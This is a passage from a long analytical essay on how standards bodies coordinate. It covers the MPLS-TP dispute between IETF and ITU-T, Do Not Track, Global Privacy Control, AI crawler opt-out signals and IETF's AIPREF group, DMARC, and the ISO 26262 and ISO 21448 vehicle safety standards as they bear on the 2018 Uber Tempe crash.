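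Sprecher and Hong (2012) replied for the IETF in *The Reasons for Selecting a Single Solution for MPLS Transport Profile (MPLS-TP)*. They argued that what staff see depends on the management software, which can look the same whatever messages the devices exchange. They called the distinction between two kinds of network circular, because one of the main differences cited was the choice of monitoring tool. They also argued that separate code points would not keep the tools apart, because carriers merge, connections cross between carriers' networks, and engineers misconfigure equipment.

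The point about software answers the concern about staff habits well, but the claims about cost are weaker. In *Last Call*, Winter (2011), an NEC engineer who reviewed the draft, objected to its firm figures for speculative costs. The published version still says, without giving data, that running both tools everywhere would more than double the cost. Events favoured the IETF on speed. It had published its core specifications by December 2011, and G.8113.1 took almost another year, though the IETF caused part of that delay.

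### What the letters achieved

G.8113.1 needed a code point from a registry whose entries the IETF controls. In November 2011 Malcolm Johnson, director of ITU's standardization bureau, offered to retitle the text to describe an alternative outside the MPLS family, and asked whether the IETF could then assign a number. Housley (2011), the IETF's chair, replied that the situation had led to ambiguous wording, which in his experience would not win consensus.

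Study Group 15 voted again in December under the traditional procedure, which lets a single member state block a text. One country blocked an unrelated text at the same meeting. Five of the 34 participating member states opposed G.8113.1, according to a circular from Johnson (2012), and it failed. G.8113.2, a parallel Recommendation based on the IETF's tools, also failed. Members could not agree that it was mature enough, according to the liaison manager's report, which Petch (2011) forwarded to the IETF in *Results from the ITU-T SG15 Plenary Meeting*.

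The study group then formally asked the IETF for the code point, and ITU named the lack of one as one reason for the failed approval. ITU's four-yearly standards assembly was due to take up G.8113.1 next. On 20 November 2012 ITU approved both G.8113.1 and G.8113.2. The IETF assigned the code point the same month, as Betts (2012) records in *Allocation of a Generic Associated Channel Type for ITU-T MPLS Transport Profile*. In an attached note, the IETF's steering group declined to endorse G.8113.1 and recommended the IETF's own tools instead.

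For monitoring, the outcome was close to the Option 2 that nobody had examined in 2008, except that G.8113.1 kept MPLS-TP in its title.

Liaison letters helped in this dispute. They put the technical conflicts on record and brought the right engineers together, and the second letter led to the end of T-MPLS. But the first letter changed nothing, and the Joint Working Team had no authority to alter either body's texts. Even the terms of the team's agreement were disputed. In the review thread that Winter joined, Huub van Helvoort maintained that a single monitoring technology had been only an assumption in the team's slides, which were labeled a mixture of assumptions, discussion points and decisions. The IETF had more leverage through the registry, but only against an organization that asked for a new number, and T-MPLS reused existing ones.

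In September 2012 the two organizations published new guidelines for working together, *Internet Engineering Task Force and International Telecommunication Union* (RFC 6756, edited by Trowbridge, Lear and colleagues, 2012). Each is to tell the other early about new work and name people to contact. When both are interested in a subject, one should normally write the full text and the other should refer to it. The guidelines discourage joint texts because the two approval procedures differ so much.

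The new guidelines changed less than their timing suggests. The organizations had published earlier versions in 1998 and 2002, so guidelines were already in place when Study Group 15 designed T-MPLS. The list of changes since 2002 mostly covers copyright, the authorization of liaison staff, preliminary groups and outdated web links. The new guidelines are not binding. They leave out Bryant and Morrow's proposal that an organization confirm its right to every code point before publishing, and they have no procedure for a dispute like the one in 2011, when each side knew what the other was doing and disagreed with it.

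### The risks in the meantime

The risk of misread packets had two owners with competing claims, the IETF and ITU-T. The IETF was responsible for MPLS and had the engineers to find the problem, but it couldn't amend the T-MPLS Recommendations. ITU-T could, but for more than two years after the first warning it did not agree to replace them. During that time some carriers put T-MPLS into live networks, and they later had to plan a move to MPLS-TP. Bryant and Morrow report no outage caused by T-MPLS, so the danger remained a well-argued prediction, but they do report data loss in their SONET example.

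The dispute did contain one smaller gap of the usual kind. The IETF owned label 14, and ITU-T owned the protocol that used it. Five years after ITU-T first revised the protocol, the IETF document still described the 2002 version.

Monitoring also suffered because carriers waited from 2009 until late 2012 for Recommendations that ITU had expected within about a year, and then got two incompatible ones. In its description of an earlier draft of G.8113.2, ITU calls the IETF's tools the default, so two carriers that use different tools can fall back on the IETF's if both have installed them. Sprecher and Hong also warned that an attacker could insert one tool's messages to disrupt a service that relies on the other. When it assigned the code point, the IETF reminded ITU-T to cover security in G.8113.1. An attack that exploits the use of both tools together does not clearly fall within the scope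 of either Recommendation, which is the closest the dispute came to leaving a risk without an owner.

### Was the competition useful?

Overlap between standards bodies has advantages, because a group that loses the argument in one can try its design in another, and buyers can then choose. Brian Carpenter, a former IETF chair, was angry about the broken agreement, but in the thread *More from ISOC on this debacle here* (2011) he advised carriers to settle the matter by agreeing on what they would buy. The IETF had itself developed in parallel two rival ways of setting up MPLS paths, and it ended work on one when vendors and operators preferred the other.

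That contest was easier to end because one organization ran both projects. Sprecher and Hong point out that market competition often produces no winner, and that equipment makers and early customers pay for both designs in the meantime. SONET and SDH, for example, coexisted for decades, and most chips ended up supporting both.

Having two designs matters more for monitoring if the tools have to work across company boundaries. Baker, a Cisco engineer, wrote in *Statement relating to today's ITU-T SG15 MPLS development decision* (2011) that neither design was necessarily inferior and that carriers normally use such tools within one network. If carriers do use them that way, the main burden falls on vendors, who have to offer both. The internet already has a similar duplication in two routing protocols, OSPF and IS-IS. Each operator picks one for its own network, and a third protocol connects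 the networks. Sprecher and Hong accept that this choice is local but say that monitored paths can cross between carriers, though they don't give figures for how many do.

A carrier that chooses a poor monitoring tool suffers much of the harm itself, so buyers have a reason to choose well. But misread packets can harm carriers that had no say in the choice. If T-MPLS had spread, the carrier that bought it would have gained the savings, while a fault at its border with a neighbour using ordinary MPLS could have lost the neighbour's traffic.

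## Signals whose meaning nobody could agree: Do Not Track and AI crawler preferences

The IETF and ITU-T argued over how networks should carry and check packets. Other standards carry a request from one party to another, so a committee has to settle both how to write the request and what the recipient must do about it. Standards bodies have tried this twice for the web, first for people who do not want companies to record their browsing, and then for publishers who do not want AI companies to use their pages.

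### One line in a browser's request

When a browser loads a news page, it contacts the news site and usually other companies with content on the page, such as advertising networks. An advertising network that appears on thousands of sites can store an identifier in the browser, recognize the same person on each site, and build a record of what they read.

Do Not Track was a header, a short line of text that the browser adds to each request. `DNT: 1` means the user does not want to be tracked, and `DNT: 0` means they agree to it. Researchers built a prototype in 2009, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission backed the idea in December 2010, and the Firefox browser offered the setting in early 2011. The header blocks nothing, so it works only if the company receiving it chooses to comply.

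W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group began meeting in September 2011 to standardize what W3C called the "technology and meaning" of Do Not Track. It wrote a separate document for each. One defined the header and the replies a site could send, and the other defined the duties of a site that received `DNT: 1`.

The group included browser makers, advertising companies and their trade associations, publishers, academics and privacy advocates. Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also started a companion group for privacy organizations that could not attend the calls and workshops (W3C, *Do-Not-Track Community Group*).

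### What counts as tracking

The advocates understood tracking to mean collecting the data. The advertising industry already ran an opt-out programme through the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA). People who used it stopped seeing adverts based on their browsing history, but companies could still collect the data for purposes such as market research. If someone read about diabetes on a health site and then visited a news site with the same advertising network, the advocates wanted `DNT: 1` to stop the network from linking the two visits. Under the industry's reading, the network could link them and keep the record as long as it did not use the record to choose adverts.

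Members also disagreed about who had to comply. The drafts put most duties on third parties, such as advertising networks, and few on the site the user meant to visit. Independent advertising companies complained that this favoured the largest internet companies, which collect a great deal of data from visitors to their own sites.

The default setting caused a third dispute. At a White House event in February 2012, the DAA promised to honour a browser signal within the year. A few months later Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send `DNT: 1` unless the user changed the setting. The drafts required the signal to reflect the user's own choice, and advertisers refused to honour Microsoft's version. Roy Fielding, an editor of the signal document and a founder of the Apache web server project, temporarily changed Apache's standard configuration to ignore the header from that browser.

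The group settled contested points through calls for objections, in which the chairs chose the text that had drawn the weakest objections. In July 2013 the chairs, law professor Peter Swire and Matthias Schunter of Intel, chose the group's own June draft of the duties over a rewrite by the DAA and its allies. Two weeks later Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the strongest advocates in the group, resigned because he saw no route to consensus. Swire left in August to join a presidential review of government surveillance, and the DAA walked out in September. W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", but Swire was among the doubters, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*.

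In August 2015 the signal document became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C asks developers to try a specification out. The duties document reached the same stage in April 2016, so the group formally ended its deadlock, probably in part because the strongest opponents had left. Under the final text, a third party that received `DNT: 1` could collect data only for a few purposes, such as security, billing and limiting how often someone sees an advert. But *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) describes these limits as practices "to which a server may claim adherence", and a site could also declare that it followed a different set of rules.

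The header was easier to finish than the duties because engineers can test whether a server reads what a browser sends, and sending it takes almost no effort. The duties required advertising companies to give up data that earned them money, and W3C could not make them do so. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and Twitter stopped in 2017. A 2013 California law only required sites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

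The project had begun with a deadlock. When W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, Jia (2019) wrote in the closing notice that "adoption has not proceeded", and W3C republished both documents as notes, which are not standards. Members then had trouble wording the reason for the closure. In an exchange that Fielding quoted, a W3C lawyer suggested blaming both the sites that would not adopt the signal and the browser makers that had stopped developing it.

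### A law that defined the duty first

In October 2020 a coalition of researchers, publishers and browser makers introduced Global Privacy Control (GPC). It is technically almost identical to Do Not Track, with a header that reads `Sec-GPC: 1`, but the coalition designed it to fit an existing law. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a business not to sell their personal information, and regulations that took effect in August 2020 required businesses to treat a browser setting as a valid request. The law defines a sale as an exchange for money or anything else of value, and voters later extended the right to opt out to cover data shared for advertising based on activity across different sites.

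In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of, among other things, ignoring the Global Privacy Control signal. Colorado has required businesses to honour such signals since July 2024, and its law settles the argument about defaults by requiring the signal to reflect the person's own choice. Other states have similar rules, and from January 2027 California will require browsers to offer a setting that sends the signal. W3C's Privacy Working Group has since taken on the Global Privacy Control specification.

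Global Privacy Control (GPC) succeeded by restricting companies less than privacy advocates had wanted. A company that receives the signal may still collect data and use it for its own purposes, and it must honor the signal only where a law requires it. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because an investigator can turn the setting on, visit a site and see whether the browser still sends data to advertising companies.

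### robots.txt

Publishers have had their own signal since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed that each website keep a file called robots.txt. The file lists the parts of the site that crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages in bulk, should avoid. Its rules are grouped by crawler name, so a site can ask one crawler to stay out and allow another. Search engines followed the convention for 28 years before the IETF published it as a standard, RFC 9309, in September 2022. The standard settled details that crawlers had handled differently, such as what to do when the file is unavailable. It also states that the rules do not control access, so a crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the pages.

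The robots.txt file controls which pages a crawler fetches, not what its operator does with them. If one crawler gathers pages for both a search index and a chatbot's training data, a publisher must accept both uses or refuse both. Google partly solved this with Google-Extended, a name that publishers can put in the file to refuse the use of their pages for Gemini, Google's AI model, without leaving Google Search. Other companies have their own names for the file, and a publisher must know each name to refuse the use it covers.

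The Internet Architecture Board held a workshop on the problem in September 2024 (Nottingham and Krishnan, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, 2026). Four months later, the IETF chartered the AI Preferences group (AIPREF), with Nottingham and Krishnan as chairs.

### What AIPREF may and may not do

According to the charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the group is to write a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting ones. The charter rules out four topics:

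- technical enforcement of preferences
- protocols that verify a crawler's identity
- registries of preferences
- auditing and other ways to make AI training more transparent

AIPREF was therefore never meant to repeat the second half of Do Not Track, but it ran into a similar dispute over what the terms in its vocabulary should cover.

Both main documents were due in August 2025. The drafting team broadly supported the approach when it met that July, but according to Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025), members had irreconcilable positions on inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions. Open Future is a think tank with a stake in the matter, since one of the vocabulary's two editors works there. Many new participants then joined, and the working group last call, the final check for objections, failed. In September 2025 the group moved both deadlines to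 August 2026. In their November slides for the IETF, the chairs told members that nobody could foresee whether the group would meet the new date.

It missed that date too. By July 2026 the attachment draft had expired because nobody had updated it in six months. The vocabulary's editors labeled their September version a basis for discussion that did not have consensus. In early November the chairs were still listing open issues for that month's IETF meeting and asking members about another meeting in February 2027.

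### Three words and a recipe

The September draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories. AI training means using content to modify the learned parameters of a generative model, which is a model that produces text, images or other content. AI use means giving content to such a model as input, unless the user provided that content directly. Search means selecting content and sending people to its source, with links and short excerpts but no generated summaries. A publisher can allow or disallow each, and the preference for any category left out is "unknown".

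Suppose a recipe site publishes `train-ai=n, search=y`, which disallows training and allows search. Under the draft:

- A company may not train a chatbot on the recipes.
- A search engine may train a model on them if the model serves only search, because the search category overrides the other two.
- A chatbot that fetches a recipe to answer a question falls under AI use, which the site left out. The preference is unknown, and the draft gives no default.
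- The same applies to an AI summary above the search results.
- A user who pastes a recipe's text into a chatbot falls outside all three categories. The group has not decided what happens if the user pastes only the link.

Names must be in lower case, so if the publisher instead types `Train-AI=n, search=y`, a compliant program discards the whole line and treats both preferences as unknown.

The definitions have kept changing. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a room poll that strongly favoured a broad definition of training covering all AI models. Opponents of a narrow definition feared that a company could train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate text, while supporters of a narrow definition did not want to cover spam filters and similar tools. Participants also agreed to leave "parameters" out of the definition. By September the editors'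 definition again referred to generative models and learned parameters.

AI use has been the hardest category. Small publishers told the April meeting that AI answers were replacing visits from search engines, and that some answers attributed garbled recipes to them. Another participant replied that controlling what readers do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of an open web. Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, makes a broader version of this argument for the EFF, which had fought for Do Not Track. Crawling also powers tools that find, preserve and analyse information, and a signal aimed at AI companies could discourage a cautious library or archive. Some participants at the April meeting asked for a list of legitimate reasons to override a preference, such as research and accessibility. Others objected that such exceptions amount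 to policy, which the IETF has no authority to set. The September draft lets recipients decide whether to comply.

In the EU, an AI crawler preference can have legal force. Copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, and the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice for these models commit to following machine-readable reservations. The law relies on these signals but does not define their categories, and the IETF group working on the definitions has not finished.

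### Four companies choose a signal

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honour one shared instruction in robots.txt. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification. A publisher writes an ordinary group of rules but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
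```

This asks every participating company not to train AI on any page of the site. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that Kelley's draft is a personal submission with no standing at the IETF, which receives more than a thousand such submissions a year. The draft's mechanism competes with a similar one in AIPREF's own attachment draft, but has the advantage that many existing crawlers can already read it. If the four companies support it and publishers adopt it, Cooper expects it may become the standard in practice, whatever the IETF decides.

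The companies agreed on the instruction more than on its effects. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that at Google the instruction will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, which AIPREF would class as AI use. OpenAI says the signal covers "foundational generative AI training", which may or may not include later adjustments to a finished model. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date. Kelley's draft also borrows AIPREF's definition of training, so the draft may change if that definition does.

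Cooper regrets that the companies did not add an equivalent signal for search, since Google and Microsoft run nearly the whole search market. Publishers who depend on search traffic care most about that choice. In June 2026 the UK competition authority ordered Google to let publishers remove their content from AI search features and to credit sources in AI results with links. Google also needs publishers' consent before using their content to adjust its models, according to The Decoder. As with GPC, a public authority defined the duty, but this one applies to only one company in one country.

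### Who sent the crawler, and did it comply?

A crawler identifies itself with a line of text that anyone can copy. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group, chartered in October 2025, is working on cryptographic signatures that would let a site verify who operates a crawler. The charter, in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers crawlers for search, archiving and AI training, as well as AI agents that visit ordinary web pages for a user. Two sets of specifications were due in April 2026, but in July the group was still discussing proposals from individual members. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication between such groups than one might expect. The two charters do fit together, but some questions fall outside both.

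| A publisher's question | AIPREF | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| What may a company do with my page? | In scope, definitions unsettled | Excluded |
| Which company sent this crawler? | Excluded | In scope, deadlines missed |
| Is this unsigned visitor a crawler or a person? | Not covered | Excluded |
| Does this crawler have a good record? | Not covered | Excluded |
| Did the company train on my page anyway? | Excluded | Not covered |

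Commercial services already sell answers to the third and fourth questions, and they can block crawlers they detect, though not reliably. The last question is harder because a single page seldom leaves a visible trace in a trained model. The EU requires a public summary of training data, but for websites the Commission's template covers only the most heavily used domains, so a small publisher may not appear. A technical rule could help, for example by requiring companies to record each page's preference when they copy it. The closest provision in AIPREF's draft would require companies to pass preferences on with any model they distribute, and the group has not decided whether to keep it.

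The IETF had good reason for this scope exclusion, because its participants design protocols and cannot inspect a company's training records. But the charter does not name another body for the task, as ISO and IEC's rules would require if one of their own committees covered the task. AIPREF is meant to consult W3C and the organizations behind photo and news formats, but only about attaching preferences to content. One formal letter it received, from ITU-T (2026), announced a project on distributed ledgers for multimedia systems, which has little to do with preferences.

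### How email sender checks recovered

Standards bodies have recovered from a failure like this before. As with caller ID, senders could fake their identity in email by putting any address in the "From" line. In March 2004 the IETF set up the MARID group to let the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Members disagreed about which of a message's several sender addresses the receiver should check. Microsoft had also applied for patents on one method, and open-source projects, including Apache, rejected its licence terms. The IETF closed the group that September.

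One of the competing methods, SPF, spread anyway, and in 2007 the IETF standardized DKIM, which lets a domain sign its mail. Neither checks the address that readers see or specifies what a mailbox provider should do with a message that fails. PayPal, a frequent target of forgers, privately arranged for Yahoo and Google to reject unsigned mail in its name. In January 2012 a group of large senders and mailbox providers published a general version called DMARC. Under DMARC, the domain in the "From" line must match the one that SPF or DKIM has verified. The domain's owner can ask providers to deliver a failing message, treat it as suspicious or reject it. An IETF working group took up DMARC in 2014 to turn it into a full standard.

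The rescue worked mainly because the companies applying the check also benefited from it. Mailbox providers want to keep forged mail away from their customers, and they can reject it on their own servers without anyone else's cooperation. An agreement among a handful of providers covered a large share of the world's inboxes. They could also make others follow, and since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy. The industry group moved faster than MARID partly because it left the mailing list problem unsolved. Messages sent through mailing lists often fail the check, and when Yahoo switched its DMARC policy to rejection in 2014, its users' messages to many lists bounced.

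Like DMARC, the shared opt-out comes from a small group of large companies, four in this case, that agreed among themselves before taking a draft to the IETF. But these four are promising to limit their own use of other people's work, so they gain less from strict compliance than a mailbox provider gains from rejecting forged mail. Mailbox providers that use DMARC also send domain owners regular reports of which servers have used their name and whether the messages passed. The shared opt-out gives publishers no comparable report on what happened to their pages.

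## Cars that fail without a fault: the limits of the vehicle safety standard

Carmakers lose money when their products cause crashes, so they have good reason to write strict standards, unlike the advertising companies that stood to lose money by honouring Do Not Track. In 2011 ISO published ISO 26262, a detailed standard for vehicle electronics. It covered electronics that malfunction, but not electronics that work as designed and still misjudge the road. The subcommittee behind it has been filling that gap since about 2016.

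### What functional safety covers

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electrical and electronic systems not malfunctioning. IEC has a general standard for it, IEC 61508, which ISO 26262 adapts to road vehicles. Its second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of safety-related systems in series production vehicles. These malfunctions can be random, such as a chip wearing out, or systematic, such as a programming error in every car of a model.

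Engineers begin by imagining a malfunction in a particular driving situation, and they rate it on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive).
- **Exposure** runs from E1 (a very rare situation) to E4 (one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time).
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (nearly everyone involved could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten could).

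The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, a company's ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault in the emergency braking computer makes a car brake as hard as it can on a motorway, with a lorry close behind. The crash could kill, so severity is S3. If drivers spend about 5% of their driving time in that situation, exposure is E3. Neither driver can do much in the second available, so controllability is C3. These ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. If the designers cap automatic braking so that more than nine in ten lorry drivers could react in time, controllability improves to C2 and the level drops to ASIL B. Another team might choose somewhat different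 ratings for the same fault.

The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake hard without a reason", and choose protective measures to match the level. In one common design, two processors run the same program and the system compares their results at every step. If one processor fails, the results differ and the system can shut the function down safely.

### When nothing has broken

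If a car's program mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a stopped car, the car brakes even though no part has malfunctioned. A second processor running the same program would make the same mistake. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* series, excluded such cases from its scope, stating that it "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well electrical and electronic systems work when they have no fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a companion standard, explains that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe".

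That assumption suits an airbag, because engineers can specify when it should inflate and test it against that specification. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) identifies as a major obstacle. ISO 26262 implicitly requires engineers to specify every function, but for a system that learns to recognize objects, the closest thing to a specification may be its training data. Testing such a system is therefore always incomplete.

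### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90, and employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over in an emergency. The system recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate. The timeline below comes from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

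| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification | System's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
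| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; recognizes an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

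The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. When it kept a classification for long enough, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

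Uber's engineers defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 0.71 g or more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the system waited one second before responding, without alerting the operator, because the engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that, it braked up to those limits only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at 0.71 g 1.2 seconds before impact would have reached the point of impact at about 18 mph instead of 39, though Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

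The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

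The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show and looked up about one second before impact, whereas an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed risk inadequately, supervised its operators weakly, and failed to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three failures to the company's safety culture. The other factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

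Uber's test division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field. About five months before the crash, the division went from two operators in each car to one. It filmed the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though earlier checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

### Which standard covered which failure

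A different standard comes closest to covering each failure. ISO 21448, the 2022 companion standard, deals with hazards in systems that have no fault. SAE International, an engineers' association, has published the J3018 guidelines for road tests.

| Failure | Closest standard | Position in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing classifications, discarded positions, no expectation of jaywalking | ISO 21448 | Not yet published |
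| Braking held back, then applied too gently to matter | ISO 21448, because the system followed an unsafe specification | Not yet published |
| Two braking systems that could not share the brakes | ISO 26262, which covers interactions between electronic systems | Published, but for series production vehicles |
| A distracted operator and little supervision | SAE J3018 | Published in 2015, voluntary |
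| No safety plan or qualified safety manager | ISO 26262's requirements on safety management | Published, but for series production vehicles |

A missing standard would be a poor explanation for the crash, because Uber knew about jaywalkers and left them out of its software. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported meeting jaywalkers, and the company used motorized dummies to train operators for them. ISO 21448 would have given its engineers a procedure for catching the omission, but they might not have followed it, since Uber applied its own drug-testing policy only sporadically.

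The restriction to series production left a second gap, because Uber's car was a prototype. Federal law did not close this gap either. The modified Volvo still met every federal vehicle standard, because none required automatic emergency braking. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit voluntary safety reports, and 16 had done so by the time of the NTSB's report. By then, California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. Arizona required no application for such tests.

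### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from a specification that is incomplete or wrong, or from technology that cannot perform well enough. These weaknesses lead to danger only under a triggering condition, such as low sun blinding a camera.

Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous ones, area 3 unknown hazardous ones and area 4 unknown harmless ones. The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level, as follows:

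1. Describe the function and its limits.
2. Identify the hazards and set a criterion for how much risk may remain.
3. Look for weaknesses and the conditions that could trigger them.
4. Where the response is unacceptable, improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or prevent foreseeable misuse.
5. Test the known scenarios.
6. Search for unknown ones through road tests and simulation. Any hazardous one that turns up becomes known and goes back through the earlier steps.
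7. Decide whether to release the function, and keep monitoring it once customers use it.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes this process for an emergency brake that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians.

The Tempe pedestrian belonged in area 2, and several of Uber's changes after the crash correspond to the options in step 4. Uber improved its software to keep an object's earlier positions and consider jaywalking. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away.

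Area 3 is harder because developers cannot list unknown scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to show by statistical testing that the risk from these scenarios is low enough. If a dangerous event occurs on average *r* times per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an event, a developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

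Uber's Tempe route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips would cover about 560,000 miles. Even if the automated system had driven all of them without a death, that would have shown only that it killed fewer than one person per 187,000 miles. US traffic killed about one person per 88 million miles in 2018. Showing with the same confidence that the system matched that rate would take more than 260 million miles without a death, and a major software update could make the earlier miles poor evidence.

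The standard leaves much of this problem to developers. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but has no measure of how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes the standard's assumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before putting vehicles on the road. Finding many new scenarios is also weak evidence of safety, because one common scenario can carry more risk than a hundred rare ones.

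### From emergency brakes to machine learning

The committee recognized the need for a companion standard while revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The work was therefore probably under way before the Tempe crash. *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reported that the developers of ISO 26262 had started the companion standard themselves.

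Their first result, ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, appeared in January 2019. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that needs approval from only a simple majority of the committee's active members. This one was aimed mainly at emergency braking and at driver assistance at levels 1 and 2 of SAE's 0-to-5 scale, where a human still drives or supervises. The NTSB put the intended level of Uber's system at 4, where a car drives itself under limited conditions. The document warned that such systems might need additional measures. The full standard followed in June 2022 and covers all levels of automation, as well as monitoring after release.

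UL, an American product safety testing organization, and the company Edge Case Research addressed the higher levels sooner. UL published their standard, UL 4600, in April 2020. It calls for developers of level 4 and 5 vehicles to provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. But the NTSB did not expect it to contain comprehensive guidance for road tests.

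Detailed guidance on machine learning took longer, arriving only in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already examined how machine learning disrupts hazard analysis and software development under the old standard. The 2019 specification included an annex on training, and the 2022 standard expressly covers weaknesses of AI algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800 runs to 172 pages and covers safety requirements for AI systems, the design and checking of training data, and the arguments a developer should make for safety. It concentrates on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks.

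ISO 21448 has been due for revision since October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 since February 2026. Outside the car industry, SC 42 and IEC's functional safety experts published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. They have since worked on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

From 2016, the committee took about three years to produce a first specification and six to produce a standard for every level of automation. ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses machine learning, came more than seven years after the 2017 analysis. Measured from the written exclusion in 2011, the three delays were about eight years, eleven years and more than thirteen years.

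### Why one committee could do most of it

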